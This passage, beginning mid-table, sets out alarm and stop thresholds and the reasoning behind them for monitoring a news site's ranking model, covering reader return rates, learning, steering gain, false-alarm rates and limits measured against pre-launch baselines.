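| Casual visitors who come back within six months | The figure is below 70 percent by more than sampling error, two months in a row | It falls below 60 percent |
| Readers who learned something worth knowing | The figure is below 64 percent by more than sampling error, two months in a row | It falls below 55 percent |
| Steering gain | It exceeds a third of the year's improvement | The panel finds that readers would not have accepted the change |
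| Click formula | Anyone proposes to change it | Not applicable: the site restores any formula changed without approval |

The rule requires two months in a row because the measures are noisy. The site's task record lists four outcomes that must not worsen. If chance alone pushes each one past its limit in 5 percent of months, a one-month rule has a 91 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year, and people soon ignore alarms that are often false. Requiring two consecutive months reduces that chance to about 10 percent, if one month's error doesn't affect the next. However, the panel then hears about a real decline a month later.

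The limits should also be set relative to the figures from before launch. If the site compared each month only with the previous one, a return rate that fell by one point a month would never look alarming, but it would be 12 points lower after a year. For this reason, Kanwal and Tran limit the total shift as well as the shift at each moment.

Thresholds can cover changes to people, surroundings and the measure of performance, as long as somebody tracks those changes. A threshold takes effect only after a change has begun, so it should be strictest for the changes that withdrawing the system would do least to reverse. For example, restoring the old model brings back the old front page the same day, but it may not bring back the readers who left.
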